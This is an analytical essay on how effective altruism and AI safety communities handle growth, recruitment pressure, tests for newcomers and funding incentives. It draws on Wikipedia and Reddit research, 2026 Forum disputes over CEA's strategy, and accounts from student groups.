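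Yudkowsky advises groups to tolerate dissent and to wait until well after expelling someone seems justified before doing it. Once a group has removed its most awkward member, the next most awkward takes their place. But he also cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that a science makes real progress only after its members stop explaining themselves to outsiders and assume a shared body of knowledge. A technical AI safety team may need to close itself off in this way, but EA has more to lose from doing so because its members are supposed to keep asking which causes matter most.

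### Casual fans, then exploiters

David Chapman, who writes about how people find meaning, gives a bleaker account in *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution*. A few creators invent something, such as a style of music or a political theory. Fanatics join them and do unpaid work, such as organising events and keeping the accounts. If outsiders can enjoy the invention without mastering its details, it also attracts casual fans, whom Chapman calls MOPs ("members of the public"). They bring money and confirm that the thing is exciting, so the creators welcome them at first. But they contribute as little as they can and prefer a milder version, which some creators then supply. The fanatics, who signed up to serve fellow enthusiasts, grow tired of serving the public.

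At this stage, people whom Chapman loosely calls sociopaths see something to exploit. They befriend the creators, copy their dress and talk, and impress the casual fans, who can't tell the difference. They also raise money better than the fanatics do, but little of it reaches the creators. When the excitement runs out, they move on. Chapman thinks a subculture works best with about six casual fans to each committed member, and that organisers burn out when the ratio passes ten to one. He gives no data for either figure, and concedes that his categories blur and that people move between them.

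EA is far from those ratios on the measure that matters to organisers, which excludes website readers because they require no work from them. Among people who did something more demanding in 2025, such as finishing a fellowship, CEA's tiers imply about one casual participant for each committed one.

Chapman's account fits EA's funding less well. In a music scene, the exploiter makes his money from the crowd, so keeping the crowd small keeps him away. Where a few large funders supply most of the money, an opportunist needs to convince only two or three grantmakers, which he could do as easily in a community of 500 people as in one of 50,000. Limiting the number of casual members would do little to protect against him.

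Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many EA members read, doubts that exploiters are the usual cause of a movement's decline. In *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he reports having seen few takeovers by exploiters. More often, he has seen decent people cooperate a little less each year and end up attacking one another, each convinced of being the movement's true heir. If he is right, screening newcomers for bad motives would not prevent this kind of decline, because everyone involved has good motives.

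### What Wikipedia's defences did to newcomers

Chapman and Yudkowsky reason from cases they remember. Researchers have measured online communities, which record who joined, what they did and when they stopped. Wikipedia is the best-documented example. It grew from hundreds of active editors in 2001 to a peak of 56,400 in March 2007, then began to lose them. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) asked whether later newcomers were worse or whether Wikipedia had started treating them worse.

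Halfaker and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers read each person's first edits without seeing the date and sorted the newcomers into vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who meant well but got it wrong, and people whose work was valuable. The volunteers often disagreed about the finer distinctions, so the researchers used only the division between the two good categories and the two bad ones, on which 93.6% of ratings matched the group's.

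The share of newcomers who were good fell from 92.2% in the first half of 2005 to 79.8% in the first half of 2006, then stayed roughly level. Editors then became more likely to undo good newcomers' work. In early 2006, 6.1% of good newcomers had an edit undone in their first session, and a year later 18.2% did. Over the same year, the share of good newcomers who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it never recovered.

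These figures allow a rough comparison between the losses from falling newcomer quality and from falling retention. Of 1,000 newcomers at the 2006 level of quality, 798 would have meant well. About 204 of those would have stayed at the early-2006 retention rate, but only about 93 at the rate a year later, a loss of about 111. If quality had never fallen, 922 would have meant well, and about 236 of those would have stayed at the early-2006 rate. The fall in quality therefore explains a loss of only about 32.

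Editors had understandable reasons to be stricter. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, urged them in 2006 to put quality before quantity, and the site had suffered a libel scandal. To keep up with the volume of edits, editors built software such as Huggle, which shows a volunteer one suspicious edit after another to approve or reject with a single click. By 2010, editors using tools like these were responsible for 40% of the cases in which a good newcomer's work was undone. By custom, a newcomer whose edit has been undone may raise it on the article's discussion page, and the editor who undid it should reply. Editors who had undone the edit by hand replied in well over half of cases, while Huggle users replied in 7%.

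Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005, and about 7% in later years. By 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Changes to existing policy pages were more likely to be undone if a newcomer made them.

Halfaker and colleagues did not run an experiment, so they cannot show that rejection made people leave. Clumsier newcomers may be more likely both to have an edit undone and to give up. Among the 1,708 newcomers whom the volunteers had judged well-meaning, having an edit undone was associated with roughly 40% lower odds of staying, after allowing for how much they had edited and when they joined. Rejection through a tool was associated with a much larger fall, but that estimate is so imprecise that the extra fall could be close to zero. Retention also fell over the years for reasons their statistics did not capture. Still, across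 740 other active wikis, the average one gained contributors and then lost them, as Wikipedia did, and most of the other patterns recurred.

For EA and AI safety, the Wikipedia result is more relevant to how communities respond to growth than to whether growth corrupts them. Wikipedia's purpose survived, but its editors feared that newcomers would lower standards, and their defence drove away more good newcomers than the drop in standards did. Something similar now happens in AI safety hiring, where machines screen applicants, who often hear nothing afterwards. But an AI safety fellowship with 120 places has to reject most applicants however kindly it treats them, whereas Wikipedia has no fixed number of editors. The comparison fits best where places are not scarce, as in reading groups and on the EA Forum, and when considering whether anyone replies to a person who asks what went wrong.

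### Forums that absorbed a surge

The standard warning about growth comes from Usenet, the internet's first big discussion system. Each September, new university students got access and broke its customs until they learned them. In September 1993, the internet provider America Online gave its customers access, and the flow of newcomers never slowed. Stanford lecturers define "Eternal September", the term named after this event, as the permanent destruction of a community's norms by an influx of newcomers.

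NoSleep, a section of the discussion site Reddit where people write and read horror stories, had a similar influx of newcomers without major trouble. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed participants about this massive, sudden and sustained growth. They attributed the good outcome to an active, well-coordinated team of administrators, a sense of community that led ordinary members to enforce the rules themselves, and software that limited the harm from rule-breaking. Members said it was easy to report disruptive posts or vote them down.

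An interview study of one successful forum can't show that these features saved it. Kiene and colleagues had no failed forum for comparison, and people who left in disgust are hard to interview. In 2017, Lin and others examined several Reddit communities that had grown suddenly for outside reasons. *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”*, a post by the Community Data Science Collective, reports that these communities kept their identities through strong moderation and voting. The post comes from the NoSleep researchers, whose theory this finding supports, but Lin and others had set out to test that theory against the pessimistic one, and they had several cases to compare.

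Growth may also displace fewer old members than it seems to. Panek, Harrison and Hou (2019) studied a sudden influx into TwoXChromosomes, a Reddit forum about women's experiences. The influx pushed out a small number of existing contributors, but the passage of time and the 2016 American presidential election had far larger effects on who stayed. The topics of discussion shifted only temporarily.

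The Reddit findings are encouraging for the EA Forum, which has moderators and voting, but less so for other parts of EA. A moderator can delete a story that breaks the rules within minutes, and readers who never post don't burden the community. But members can't vote down a grant application from someone who uses the right vocabulary without meaning it. Reddit's voting also gives new members as much say as old ones, so it protects a community's standards only while newcomers share them or are few. NoSleep's newcomers had presumably come because they liked horror stories, while newcomers to EA have often come for a particular cause, a job or a friend, and have more to learn about what the community is for.

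### The dispute over CEA's growth strategy

In 2026 EA members argued over whether growth was already doing this kind of damage. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, Harri Besceli (posting as hbesceli, 2026) claimed that EA was dying as a community and as an intellectual project, regardless of its attendance figures. He had worked on CEA's support for groups until 2021 and had recently left his job as a fund manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds community building. He said the piece was more combative than he had wanted.

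Besceli starts from the idea that EA is a question, how to do the most good, rather than a set of answers. The people who run a funnel have usually decided in advance which careers it should lead to. He partly blames himself, because he once judged grants to group organisers by whether their members got such careers. Community builders who aim for engagement also find it easiest to engage people who already agree. Those who accept EA's principles but doubt some of its conclusions get fewer opportunities and feel less welcome, so they drift away. Besceli cites Yudkowsky on this point and fears the hollowing-out that Chapman described.

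Besceli thinks experienced members leave for a different reason. Once they have found a job that counts, the funnel has nothing more to offer them. Many now call themselves "EA-adjacent". Of the long-standing members he knows, none belongs to a local group and only a few are active on the Forum. They know much about EA that was never written down, so newcomers lose the chance to learn it from them. Besceli would start with this core group, by making something they want to belong to, and would ask whether members and organisations apply EA's principles before asking how many there are.

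His evidence is thin. He cites a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology, and otherwise relies mostly on people he knows. Tristan Katz, a community builder in Switzerland, replied that neither kind of evidence shows much, and that the long-time members Katz knows still identify with EA. Katz also rejected the premise, arguing that EA has always included acting on the answers, so persuading people to change careers is the purpose. Katz's analogy was a science teacher, who can explain how a cell works and still teach students to question things. Another commenter asked whether EA's answers deserve as much confidence as cell biology. Katz fell back on comparing EA to economics or conservation biology, and a third commenter objected that economists vigorously dispute the arguments about AI catastrophe. The analogy holds only to the extent that newcomers are told which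 answers are disputed. Katz says that Swiss groups do tell them, and ask them to work out their own priorities.

Arden Koehler, a long-time member, thought EA had gone through a quiet period after FTX and had since recovered. She and her friends rarely go to local groups or post on the Forum, but they work on important problems, donate, and talk about how to do the most good. She granted that people who expect powerful AI soon feel they have less time for open debate, which makes EA feel less like a question. If she is right, Besceli has mistaken a change in where veterans meet for a loss of interest. Another commenter, ElliotTep, pointed out that people in EA jobs get plenty of community from colleagues and friends, and that local organisers are often less experienced than the veterans they would serve.

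That may be good for the veterans, but a student at her first meeting can't watch how Koehler reasons if Koehler reasons among friends. So Besceli's concern about who passes on the unwritten part remains, even if the veterans are as committed as ever. Some veterans also agreed with him on the larger question. One who had followed EA's principles for about 14 years had little interest left in its institutions, and Ryan Carey found the community no longer intellectually lively.

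Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's growth work, replied that a question nobody acts on helps no one, which is why CEA counts actions. She accepted that every measure has drawbacks and can distort behaviour once people aim at it. She argued that both faster and slower growth have downsides, and asked for any evidence that CEA's work was harming the community. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued more strongly against caution. He agreed with Besceli that growth is good only if EA is working well, but said that if it is, forgoing growth would be extremely bad. Chappell is optimistic that it is. Someone who shares his optimism should accept some dilution so that more people do good, but someone who shares Besceli's doubts should first find out whether EA is working well.

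Growth is hard to blame for the veterans' withdrawal, because they were already withdrawing in 2023 and 2024, when use of most CEA programmes was falling. The FTX scandal explains that timing better. Besceli treats the scandal separately, as a loss of trust that better publicity will not repair, but it could account for much of what he attributes to the funnel. He could answer that CEA's recruiting methods date from well before 2022 and that the damage built up slowly. His case would then be against recruiting people towards fixed answers at any speed, and CEA could grow without doing that.

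Other commenters looked for causes outside recruitment. Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI, suggested that the AI company Anthropic had become EA's implicit centre of money and leadership, and that the rest of the movement might end up as its recruiting pipeline. Others disputed how far this had happened. If Ngo is right, EA's aims could shift even without newcomers, because existing members would follow the jobs and donations.

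### How satisfied older members are

The best data in the dispute came from the 2024 EA Survey, which James Herbert of EA Netherlands cited. Overall satisfaction with the community had stayed stable. Members who joined longer ago were less satisfied than recent ones, as Besceli would expect, but both groups said they were about equally likely to stay involved. This fits Koehler's description, since people can be unhappy with an institution and still intend to keep doing what it was set up for.

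The survey mostly predates the disputed growth strategy. Fran, a commenter, noted that CEA's chief executive arrived in February 2024 and that the strategy followed perhaps six to twelve months later. The 2024 results are therefore a baseline, and Herbert wanted to know whether later surveys would change Besceli's mind.

Even a later survey could mislead. If the least satisfied veterans leave, the average satisfaction of those who remain rises, as in Yudkowsky's example, so a community can look content while it is losing its critics. The existing survey may already understate discontent among older members, because it counts only those still answering. It also can't separate the effect of joining in 2015 from the effect of nine years in the community. In the Reddit study, more contributors left with the passage of time alone than because of a surge of newcomers, and some of EA's older members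 would have lost interest under any strategy.

Nobody in the dispute had a recent figure for how many people leave the community. One commenter recalled an estimate from about 2017 that roughly 2% of early members left each year. If that were still true, a community growing by 25% a year would have about two veterans for every newcomer, and Besceli's main problem would be getting the veterans to turn up. Rethink Priorities could get a better estimate by tracking respondents across surveys and asking those who stop replying why they stopped.

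## What should newcomers have to agree with, and how hard may recruiters push?

Besceli objects to recruiting people towards fixed answers, which leaves open what a community should ask of them. It could ask newcomers to share its principles, such as concern for strangers and a willingness to change one's mind, to share its conclusions about which causes matter most, or only to do good work, whatever their reasons. The choice affects who can join. A nurse who cares about every child equally but thinks malaria is more urgent than AI shares the principles and disputes the conclusions. An engineer who studies deception by AI models because he enjoys the puzzle may offer only the work.

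### Principles

Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, named the four principles CEA has chosen. Scope sensitivity means treating saving a thousand lives as much more important than saving ten. Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true rather than defending one's own ideas. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, even if they are far away or unlike oneself. Recognising trade-offs means accepting that time and money spent on one problem are not available for another. EA Global's staff consider how well applicants understand and apply these principles, so someone with an unusual cause can get in by making a good case for it.

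Robinson mainly argues that people committed to principles can change as knowledge changes. He credits EA's habits of mind for its early attention to pandemics and AI, and doubts that a community devoted only to making AI safe would cope as well with the next problem. He also values the mixing of causes. For example, AI safety advocates have asked animal-welfare campaigners how to press companies into adopting voluntary standards.

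Robinson argues partly from his own history. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but he thought the subject was a delusion of privileged technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. He later joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted a career in helping others as much as he could, and he worked there on global health and farm animals. He came to accept the case for AI safety after many hours of talking with people who disagreed with him about causes but shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor. He grants that other people have the opposite experience, losing interest in the philosophy and then becoming interested in a concrete cause.

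Some readers found the list of principles too vague to guide anyone. Almost nobody would deny that trade-offs exist, and one reader thought scope sensitivity was already part of impartiality. Others wanted the list to include honesty or transparency, particularly after FTX. A principle that everybody accepts can't distinguish between applicants, so the test is whether they act on it. As Besceli points out, that is much harder to assess than whether someone has read the right books.

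CEA's practice also leans towards particular conclusions. At the EA Global conferences of 2023, about 43% of main-stage content was about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), 14% about global health and development and 10% about animal welfare. The remaining third wasn't about any single cause. Robinson expects AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worries that this can go too far.

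He is frank about the reasons. CEA's staff tend to favour existential risk, and most of its funding came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned mainly with emerging technologies. He would feel it was wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals. CEA has also deferred to senior people in EA, and he suspects this can become circular. If leaders favour existential risk in a survey, CEA may invite more people from that field to the next leaders' meeting and then survey that group.

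### Conclusions

Asking newcomers to share the conclusions has one advantage over all this: it is more candid. If a group says it exists to reduce risks from AI, the nurse knows at once that it isn't for her. Besceli doesn't favour fixed answers, but he thinks recruiters who mainly want to send people into AI safety would be more honest to recruit for it directly.

Shared conclusions also let people get on with the work. The first commenter on an attack on student groups described below, apparently William MacAskill, argues that it is very hard for one group both to work out what is true and to change the world. To someone who thinks the end of the world is near, he says, a colleague who disagrees is at best useless and at worst harmful, because the colleague spreads misinformation. He disliked this pressure and had felt it himself. Still, a team that kept reopening the question would get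 little done.

Organisers' time is also limited. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, the text of an early 2023 talk apparently by Jessica McCurdy, describes an invented organiser called Overly Open Otis. A member who has suffered from some problem asks the group to spend time on it, and Otis agrees on the grounds that people in EA disagree about lots of things. The group then has less time for causes that might do many times more good, and outsiders notice that a movement supposedly about effectiveness is following its members' personal attachments. But Otis's mistake is to abandon impartiality, so the example supports testing newcomers' principles at least as well as it supports testing their conclusions.

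In 2022, Luke Freeman of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, argued against testing whether newcomers agree with particular conclusions. A book by MacAskill was about to bring EA a wave of attention, and Freeman thought the movement could come to look either devoted to particular conclusions or united by a commitment to using reason and evidence to do good. He accepted that a movement built on shared conclusions would be easier to coordinate, but he expected it to stay much smaller and thought outsiders could dismiss its members as nerds who had read too many philosophy papers. He preferred a "big tent", and later had to explain that he meant a broad range of views, not rapid growth.

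He had just heard from a new pledger who helped run a local group and had gone to an EAGx conference. The pledger left the conference feeling "discouraged and embarrassed" about not earning enough to make donating a vocation and having no plan to change career. Giving What We Can was trying to avoid this by presenting its pledge as an invitation to those it suits.

One critic replied that Freeman's proposals were easier to applaud than to carry out, because time spent on less committed people is taken from those likely to achieve more. Another commenter answered that a broad welcome wastes some effort if EA is right about its causes, but a narrow one turns away people whose skills or ideas EA will need if it is wrong. The critic thought EA could allow for its uncertainty and still put its best guess first. That is reasonable for a funder dividing a budget, but less so for deciding whom to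 admit, since people who think the best guess is mistaken are the most likely to improve it.

### Leaving over the conclusions

Some people who accept the principles do seem to leave because of the conclusions. A French member who had been convinced almost at once noticed how closely he matched the usual recruit, and asked people who had kept their distance why they had. They often said that they disagreed with EA's choice of causes or that members had dismissed topics they cared about. He did not count the answers, and people who drifted away out of boredom may have given a more flattering reason. Still, Besceli reports the same pattern from inside the organisations.

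Recruiters' good intentions do not entirely solve the problem. One university organiser tried to teach only the method and let students find their own causes. Students were suspicious until he gave examples, then fixed on the examples and remembered EA as "the malaria thing". One student thought he could do most good in nuclear fusion. The organiser suggested that he estimate how large, neglected and solvable the problem was, but months later had seen no figures. Nobody pushed the student towards AI, but AI was the cause with courses, contacts and money. Calls for applications to AI safety fellowships arrived almost every month, while the organiser had to track down the older brother of a primary-school friend to find the student a fusion engineer to talk to.

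### Only the work: the dispute in AI safety

When others can check a newcomer's work, the newcomer's motives matter little and the case for judging only the work is strong. For example, if an engineer finds a flaw in a model's safeguards, others can confirm it. A field that asks only for good work can recruit from government, business and the whole technology industry.

The dispute in 2026 was mostly about managers and operations staff. A small team that was itself trying to move into such work held seven interviews with senior people at AI safety organisations and received one written reply. Some respondents put commitment to the mission first, because a new employee can learn about the field on the job but an employer can do little about indifference. Others thought that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects had already shown enough commitment, and that further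 screening lost good people. Several said that a capable senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation reported a very large benefit from hiring such a person with no background in the field, but this is a single success, and employers have less reason to volunteer their failures.

A commenter on the interviews made the complaint more sharply, arguing that AI safety asks experienced people to risk their careers on a new field that depends on discretionary donations, and to share the reputation of its more volatile personalities. The commenter argued that also demanding full mission alignment gives the best candidates another reason to stay away.

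Another commenter, who had run a small AI safety organisation in Australia and New Zealand, defended the demand. He doubted that newcomers could understand the field in weeks, because people in it see the world in very different ways that a few bullet points don't capture. He also argued that jobs change. An organisation can hire an accountant who doesn't care about the mission if he will always be an accountant. But a good accountant will expect promotion, and the organisation must either refuse him, with some awkwardness, or let him make decisions that depend on the mission. Even if it refuses, another organisation may see his AI safety experience and give him a role he is unsuited to.

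This is a good reason to ask about the accountant's commitment when he is up for promotion and the employer has seen a few years of his decisions, but a weaker one when he first applies. The interviewers also suspected that employers mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment, the same problem career changers met in questions about their values.

Employers' records could help settle the rest of the disagreement. The mission-first view implies that skilled outsiders will decide badly when the mission conflicts with ordinary professional practice, while the opposing view implies that committed insiders without professional experience will do the ordinary work badly. The interviewers knew of no systematic test of either prediction.

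In the comment apparently by MacAskill, he suggested that AI safety should have its own movement now that it is large and gets so much attention. EA could then return to asking how to do the most good, with AI as one possible answer. The two communities could use different tests for newcomers, so someone worried about AI could join the AI safety movement without taking on EA's whole outlook. Someone replied that many people, themselves included, had reached AI safety by applying EA's principles, and that it would be wrong to push them out. The two positions are compatible if people can belong to both movements, as many already do.

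### Pressure in student groups

Whichever test a group adopts, its organisers can apply it fairly or talk people into passing it. In 2022 a student who had long known about EA wrote about why he and several friends had stayed out. One friend now works in a career 80,000 Hours recommends, and often asks herself what an EA member would do. She never joined, because the introductory talk made her feel she couldn't half-join. Another friend raised objections in the first session of a fellowship. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and spent the following weeks building on the claims he had disputed.

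A committee member's offer of a walk and career advice put the student off and reminded him of religious societies. He later learned that some organisers read introductions from a script and kept notes on private conversations in a database without asking. One organiser admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, he would "kind of want to" play them.

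He thought such methods consistently select for one kind of person. He imagined Alice, who has argued with communists and cryptocurrency enthusiasts and knows that a persuasive case may still be wrong, and Bob, who arrives at university hoping someone will tell him what to do. An organiser who wants committed members by the summer will spend his time on Bob. If many groups do this, EA ends up with fewer people who can spot its mistakes. Organisers won't notice, because people like Alice leave without explaining why.

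Alice and Bob are invented, as a commenter pointed out, and it is just as easy to imagine a sceptic who is drawn to EA and a follower who joins something else. The evidence that EA has a wider reputation as a cult is also slight. At one freshers' fair, another organiser overheard about ten groups of three call EA a cult, out of 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed. That is 1% to 1.5%, though he can't have heard everyone.

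In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), Dave Banerjee explained why he had resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group. Three months after getting involved, he was flown to San Francisco for EA Global, where he had about thirty one-to-one meetings, and then a retreat for community builders. At the retreat, he nodded along to discussions of ideas that were new to him. Almost everyone told him that AI safety mattered most, and he went home believing it. Other members rewarded him for saying so. When he later had doubts, he found that he had to justify them, though nobody asked believers for their reasons.

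Banerjee thinks retreats lower people's defences because a student far from home does not want to contradict her hosts and, with no time to look up the counterarguments, ends up trusting the people around her. McCurdy, who then ran CEA's university groups team, replied that retreats also give students a rare chance to think about large questions and to meet people who have acted on their answers. She agreed that everyone needs another community to go back to. Both points could be true of the same retreat, which suggests sending students the reading, including the best criticism, two weeks beforehand.

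As president, Banerjee treated others the way he felt he had been treated. At the end of one fellowship, he asked his five participants which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health, and two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He urged those last two to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

This habit can raise the share of a group that favours AI safety without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 students finish a fellowship and 40 of them favour AI safety, the proportion in his group. Organisers encourage those 40, and half of them stay. Nobody encourages the other 60, and one in ten stays. The group now has 26 members, and 20 of them, or 77%, favour AI safety. Next year's newcomers will find that about three-quarters of the thoughtful people they meet agree about AI, and will reasonably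 treat that as evidence about AI, although it mostly reflects whom the organisers encouraged.

Banerjee also thinks the course itself filters out some newcomers. He describes, with admitted exaggeration, a syllabus that starts with effective charities and animals, moves on to the end of the world and AI, and finishes by asking participants what they think. Robinson describes the same order more calmly. The first three weeks use examples from global health and animal welfare, the next three cover the long-term future and AI, and the last weeks encourage participants to think for themselves. By then, those who cared about the early topics may have concluded that the group is really about something else. Groups could easily test this by teaching the causes in different orders to different cohorts.

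He suspects that he overestimates how much discussion leaders influence people, and that people become highly engaged mainly because they already thought in similar ways. If so, part of his case is weaker, because the groups are selecting people more than converting them. That would reflect better on the organisers, but it would not make the members' agreement any better as evidence for their views.

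### Grants judged by career moves

Besceli's experience helps explain why organisers behave like this. From 2018 to 2021 he managed CEA's Community Building Grants, which paid people to run groups. He decided whether to renew a grant mainly from case studies of members who had gone on to potentially impactful jobs. He now thinks this was a mistake, because it gave organisers a strong reason to push members towards careers that CEA would recognise, whether or not the members agreed or the careers suited them.

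Organisers were often their members' career advisers too. Suppose an organiser needs three case studies to keep his grant and has two. A medical student asks him whether to leave medicine for AI policy. He thinks she would do slightly more good as a doctor, but he isn't sure. He could earn his renewal without lying, just by mentioning the policy fellowship first, introducing her to someone who loves the work, and letting her find out about the drawbacks herself. She can't allow for his interest because she doesn't know about it. Besceli compares such an organiser to a university careers adviser whose job depends on students entering particular professions, and says he would be very wary of sending anyone to such a person.

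He admits he can't tell how much harm the system did. He thinks funders still commonly judge groups this way, but isn't certain. CEA's current growth figures also count people in high-impact jobs, but they cover CEA's programmes as a whole, and Li and colleagues left the Community Building Grants out of the 2025 count. Using such a count to decide whether one adviser keeps his income does more damage. If CEA wants career changes to be its main measure from 2027, it will matter whether it also sets targets for individual organisers.

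Organisers' pay is also disputed. Banerjee called his own pay outrageous and said it hadn't made him take the role more seriously. He wanted payments based on need or, failing that, cut to around $15 an hour. McCurdy answered that pay had let her give up part-time jobs and work on her group. CEA had already made organisers ask for its stipends, but most of the money came from a separate Open Philanthropy scheme. A flat hourly wage gives an organiser much less reason to steer newcomers than a grant that depends on results.

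Funders could also reward things that are closer to what they want. CEA already turns down some would-be organisers who agree with EA's ideas but don't understand the arguments. McCurdy said this was about the most common reason for refusing support. A funder could extend this to members by asking a few from each group for the best argument against their chosen career. It could also ask people who left what they thought of the advice. The student who wrote in 2022 suggested buying them pizza in return.

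### What honest recruitment requires

An honest organiser has to tell a newcomer what the group wants from her, how sure it is of its views, and what he stands to gain. He could briefly tell the medical student that the group hopes some members will change career, that most of its organisers think AI is the most pressing problem while many well-informed people disagree, and that his funder will ask how many members have changed jobs. She can then take his incentives into account when weighing his advice, which may still be good.

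The student's 2022 essay proposes that, in everything else, organisers should avoid any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. He recommends asking a few friends outside EA, since organisers seem to lose their sense of what looks odd. By this rule, a group may keep notes on its conversations if it asks permission first. It may also offer free pizza at a discussion, but should not make friendship or respect depend on saying that AI safety is important. One commenter applied the idea to books, because giving them away had reminded some people of free Bibles. A group in Boston lends them instead, which suggests that the reader will finish the book and may disagree with it.

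Tristan Katz, who compared community builders to science teachers, sees nothing wrong with directing people into AI safety careers. A teacher who explains the greenhouse effect may well encourage pupils to become climate scientists. But the teacher's salary doesn't depend on how many do, so the comparison justifies teaching conclusions but not hiding a stake in what the pupil chooses. Katz also thinks that confidence should vary with the claim. He argues that most people already accept that future generations matter, but that the view that they matter most is disputed, and he hasn't seen groups teach it as settled. Many people worry that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, but even within EA there is no consensus that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe by default.

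Félix Dorn, a communications professional, raised a more practical objection to Besceli, who wants EA to inform people, "warts and all", rather than persuade them. Dorn thinks that newcomers don't yet care about the movement's faults, that they want to know whether it can help them do good, and that only a simple message will reach them when so much else competes for their attention. He defends ordinary persuasion techniques, such as mentioning who else has joined, as long as the offer is worth having.

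He is right about posters, which have no room for a history of FTX. His argument gets weaker as the group asks for more. A student who attends a talk risks an hour, but one who leaves medicine risks years, and by then the organiser has had many chances to tell her the rest. Simple messages can also mislead. A poster that reads "How can you do the most good with your career?" is accurate if the group would look for a fusion engineer on a member's behalf, and misleading if its organisers only follow up with people who answer "AI".

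Worrying too much about these risks can also do harm. The speaker in *Potential pitfalls*, who drew on anecdotes from almost seven years around university groups, later decided that she had overreacted to the risks. For about a year she had been less openly enthusiastic about student groups than she thought they deserved. Her ideal group puts no pressure on anyone to adopt particular views or careers. Its organisers know at least one cause well enough to argue about it in detail, and people who decide that EA isn't for them leave thinking the organisers are humble and reasonable.

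## What motives bring people in, and does more money change the mix?

Newcomers have something to gain too, and most have several reasons for joining. In the comments on MacAskill's *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), a student said they went to one of their first EA events partly because they wanted a job. The same student claimed to have behaved altruistically since childhood, long before EA had any money to offer. They wrote that if they met themselves for the first time, they would trust themselves "a bit but not a lot", partly because hundreds of other undergraduates were also somewhere near AI safety research.

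Both communities try to recruit people who want to help others, but some people join out of fear. Many recent applicants to Kairos's programmes mention the break-in at Hugging Face, and a father who thinks AI could kill his children is acting partly for himself and his family. His fear is useful to the field because only a safer world would relieve it, unless he decides that buying a house in New Zealand would keep his family safe. Curious people may work on a hard problem for little pay, then lose interest when the work becomes routine. Someone who joins for the friends will work hard for a group she likes, but may find it hard to tell them they are wrong.

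The motives that worry gatekeepers most are career, status and pay. Besceli's impression, for which he has no count, is that people increasingly come to events such as EA Global because it will be useful to them, and less because they care about EA. People can easily have both motives, since an engineer who wants to prevent a catastrophe still needs a job to do it.

### When self-interest is harmless

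Self-interest does little harm in work that others can check, provided that good results also earn the rewards. One commenter on MacAskill's post gave the example of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective. The commenter would be pleased if a health charity reorganised its work purely to win GiveWell's recommendation and the donations that follow. The charity could win it only by producing evidence that its programme works, so nobody would need to judge the director's motives.

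In much of AI safety, the rewards don't follow the results so closely. Suppose a researcher can spend a year either checking other people's safety claims, which is worth 10 to the field and 1 to his career, or writing a paper that will impress AI companies, which is worth 2 to the field and 5 to his career. If he gives the field a weight of w and his career a weight of 1 − w, he will choose the checking when 10w + (1 − w) is more than 2w + 5(1 − w), which is true when w is above one third. So he will do the more useful work even if he cares almost twice as much about his career as about the field.

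If AI companies raise their pay and the paper becomes worth 20 to his career, he will choose the checking only when w is above 0.70. A researcher with a w of 0.5 did the useful checking before the raise but doesn't now. His friends may call this value drift, but he is responding to different offers with the same values.

A funder who could recognise good checking could solve the problem by paying for it. In the first case, if the checking were worth 6 to his career, he would choose it even if he cared nothing for the field. A funder who can't tell good checking from bad has to rely on w. MacAskill makes this point when he says he expects people who want to improve the world for its own sake to stay longer, and to decide better when their income doesn't depend on deciding well.

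An interviewer therefore needs to know not only whether an applicant is sincere today, but also what other offers the applicant is likely to get and whether anyone would notice if the work suffered.

### The warning of 2022

In April 2022 the Forum user CitizenTen published "The Vultures Are Circling", which warned that people were learning to fake an interest in EA for money. CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with grants of six or seven figures. The Atlas Fellowship was offering scholarships of $50,000 with no conditions. CitizenTen had also heard of online chat groups for gaming the application process, and of people who boasted that they had only needed to pretend to care.

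CitizenTen nevertheless opposed the obvious remedies, arguing that funders who took fewer risks would become like any other cautious institution. Testing people for agreement with EA's consensus would damage a community that valued independent thought, and a ban on funding the very young would waste talent. CitizenTen offered no alternative, but said the problem was still only a "whisper" and that sincere applicants far outnumbered the others.

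Commenters asked how common the faking was and what the evidence was. One objected that the post gave no support for its main claim, while another thought the claim plausible enough to discuss without proof. CitizenTen conceded that the evidence consisted of hearsay, anecdotes and conversations. Such evidence can show that some people were pretending, but it would look much the same whether a few people were boasting in several places or many people were. CitizenTen also agreed that describing the problem in public might make it worse by telling more people that money was available.

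MacAskill answered the wider worry about money the following month. CEA had once paid its staff £15,000 a year to work in a basement. By then, Sam Bankman-Fried had an estimated $24 billion and meant to give nearly all of it away. Spending only the investment returns on the fortunes promised to EA's causes would mean giving away about $2 billion a year. EA could fail by wasting the money and damaging its culture, but MacAskill thought it more likely to fail by doing too little with the money, because people criticise projects that go wrong and rarely notice those that nobody started.

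To show why a funder should tolerate waste, he imagined 100 grants of $100,000 each. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but the last demonstrates a way to spend $100 million that is 20% better than the funder's next best option. The funder has gained the equivalent of $20 million by spending $10 million. By this reasoning, a few opportunists among the 99 hardly matter. But the example works only if the funder can recognise the successful grant. Otherwise, some of the $100 million will go to whoever describes their results best, and opportunists may be good at that.

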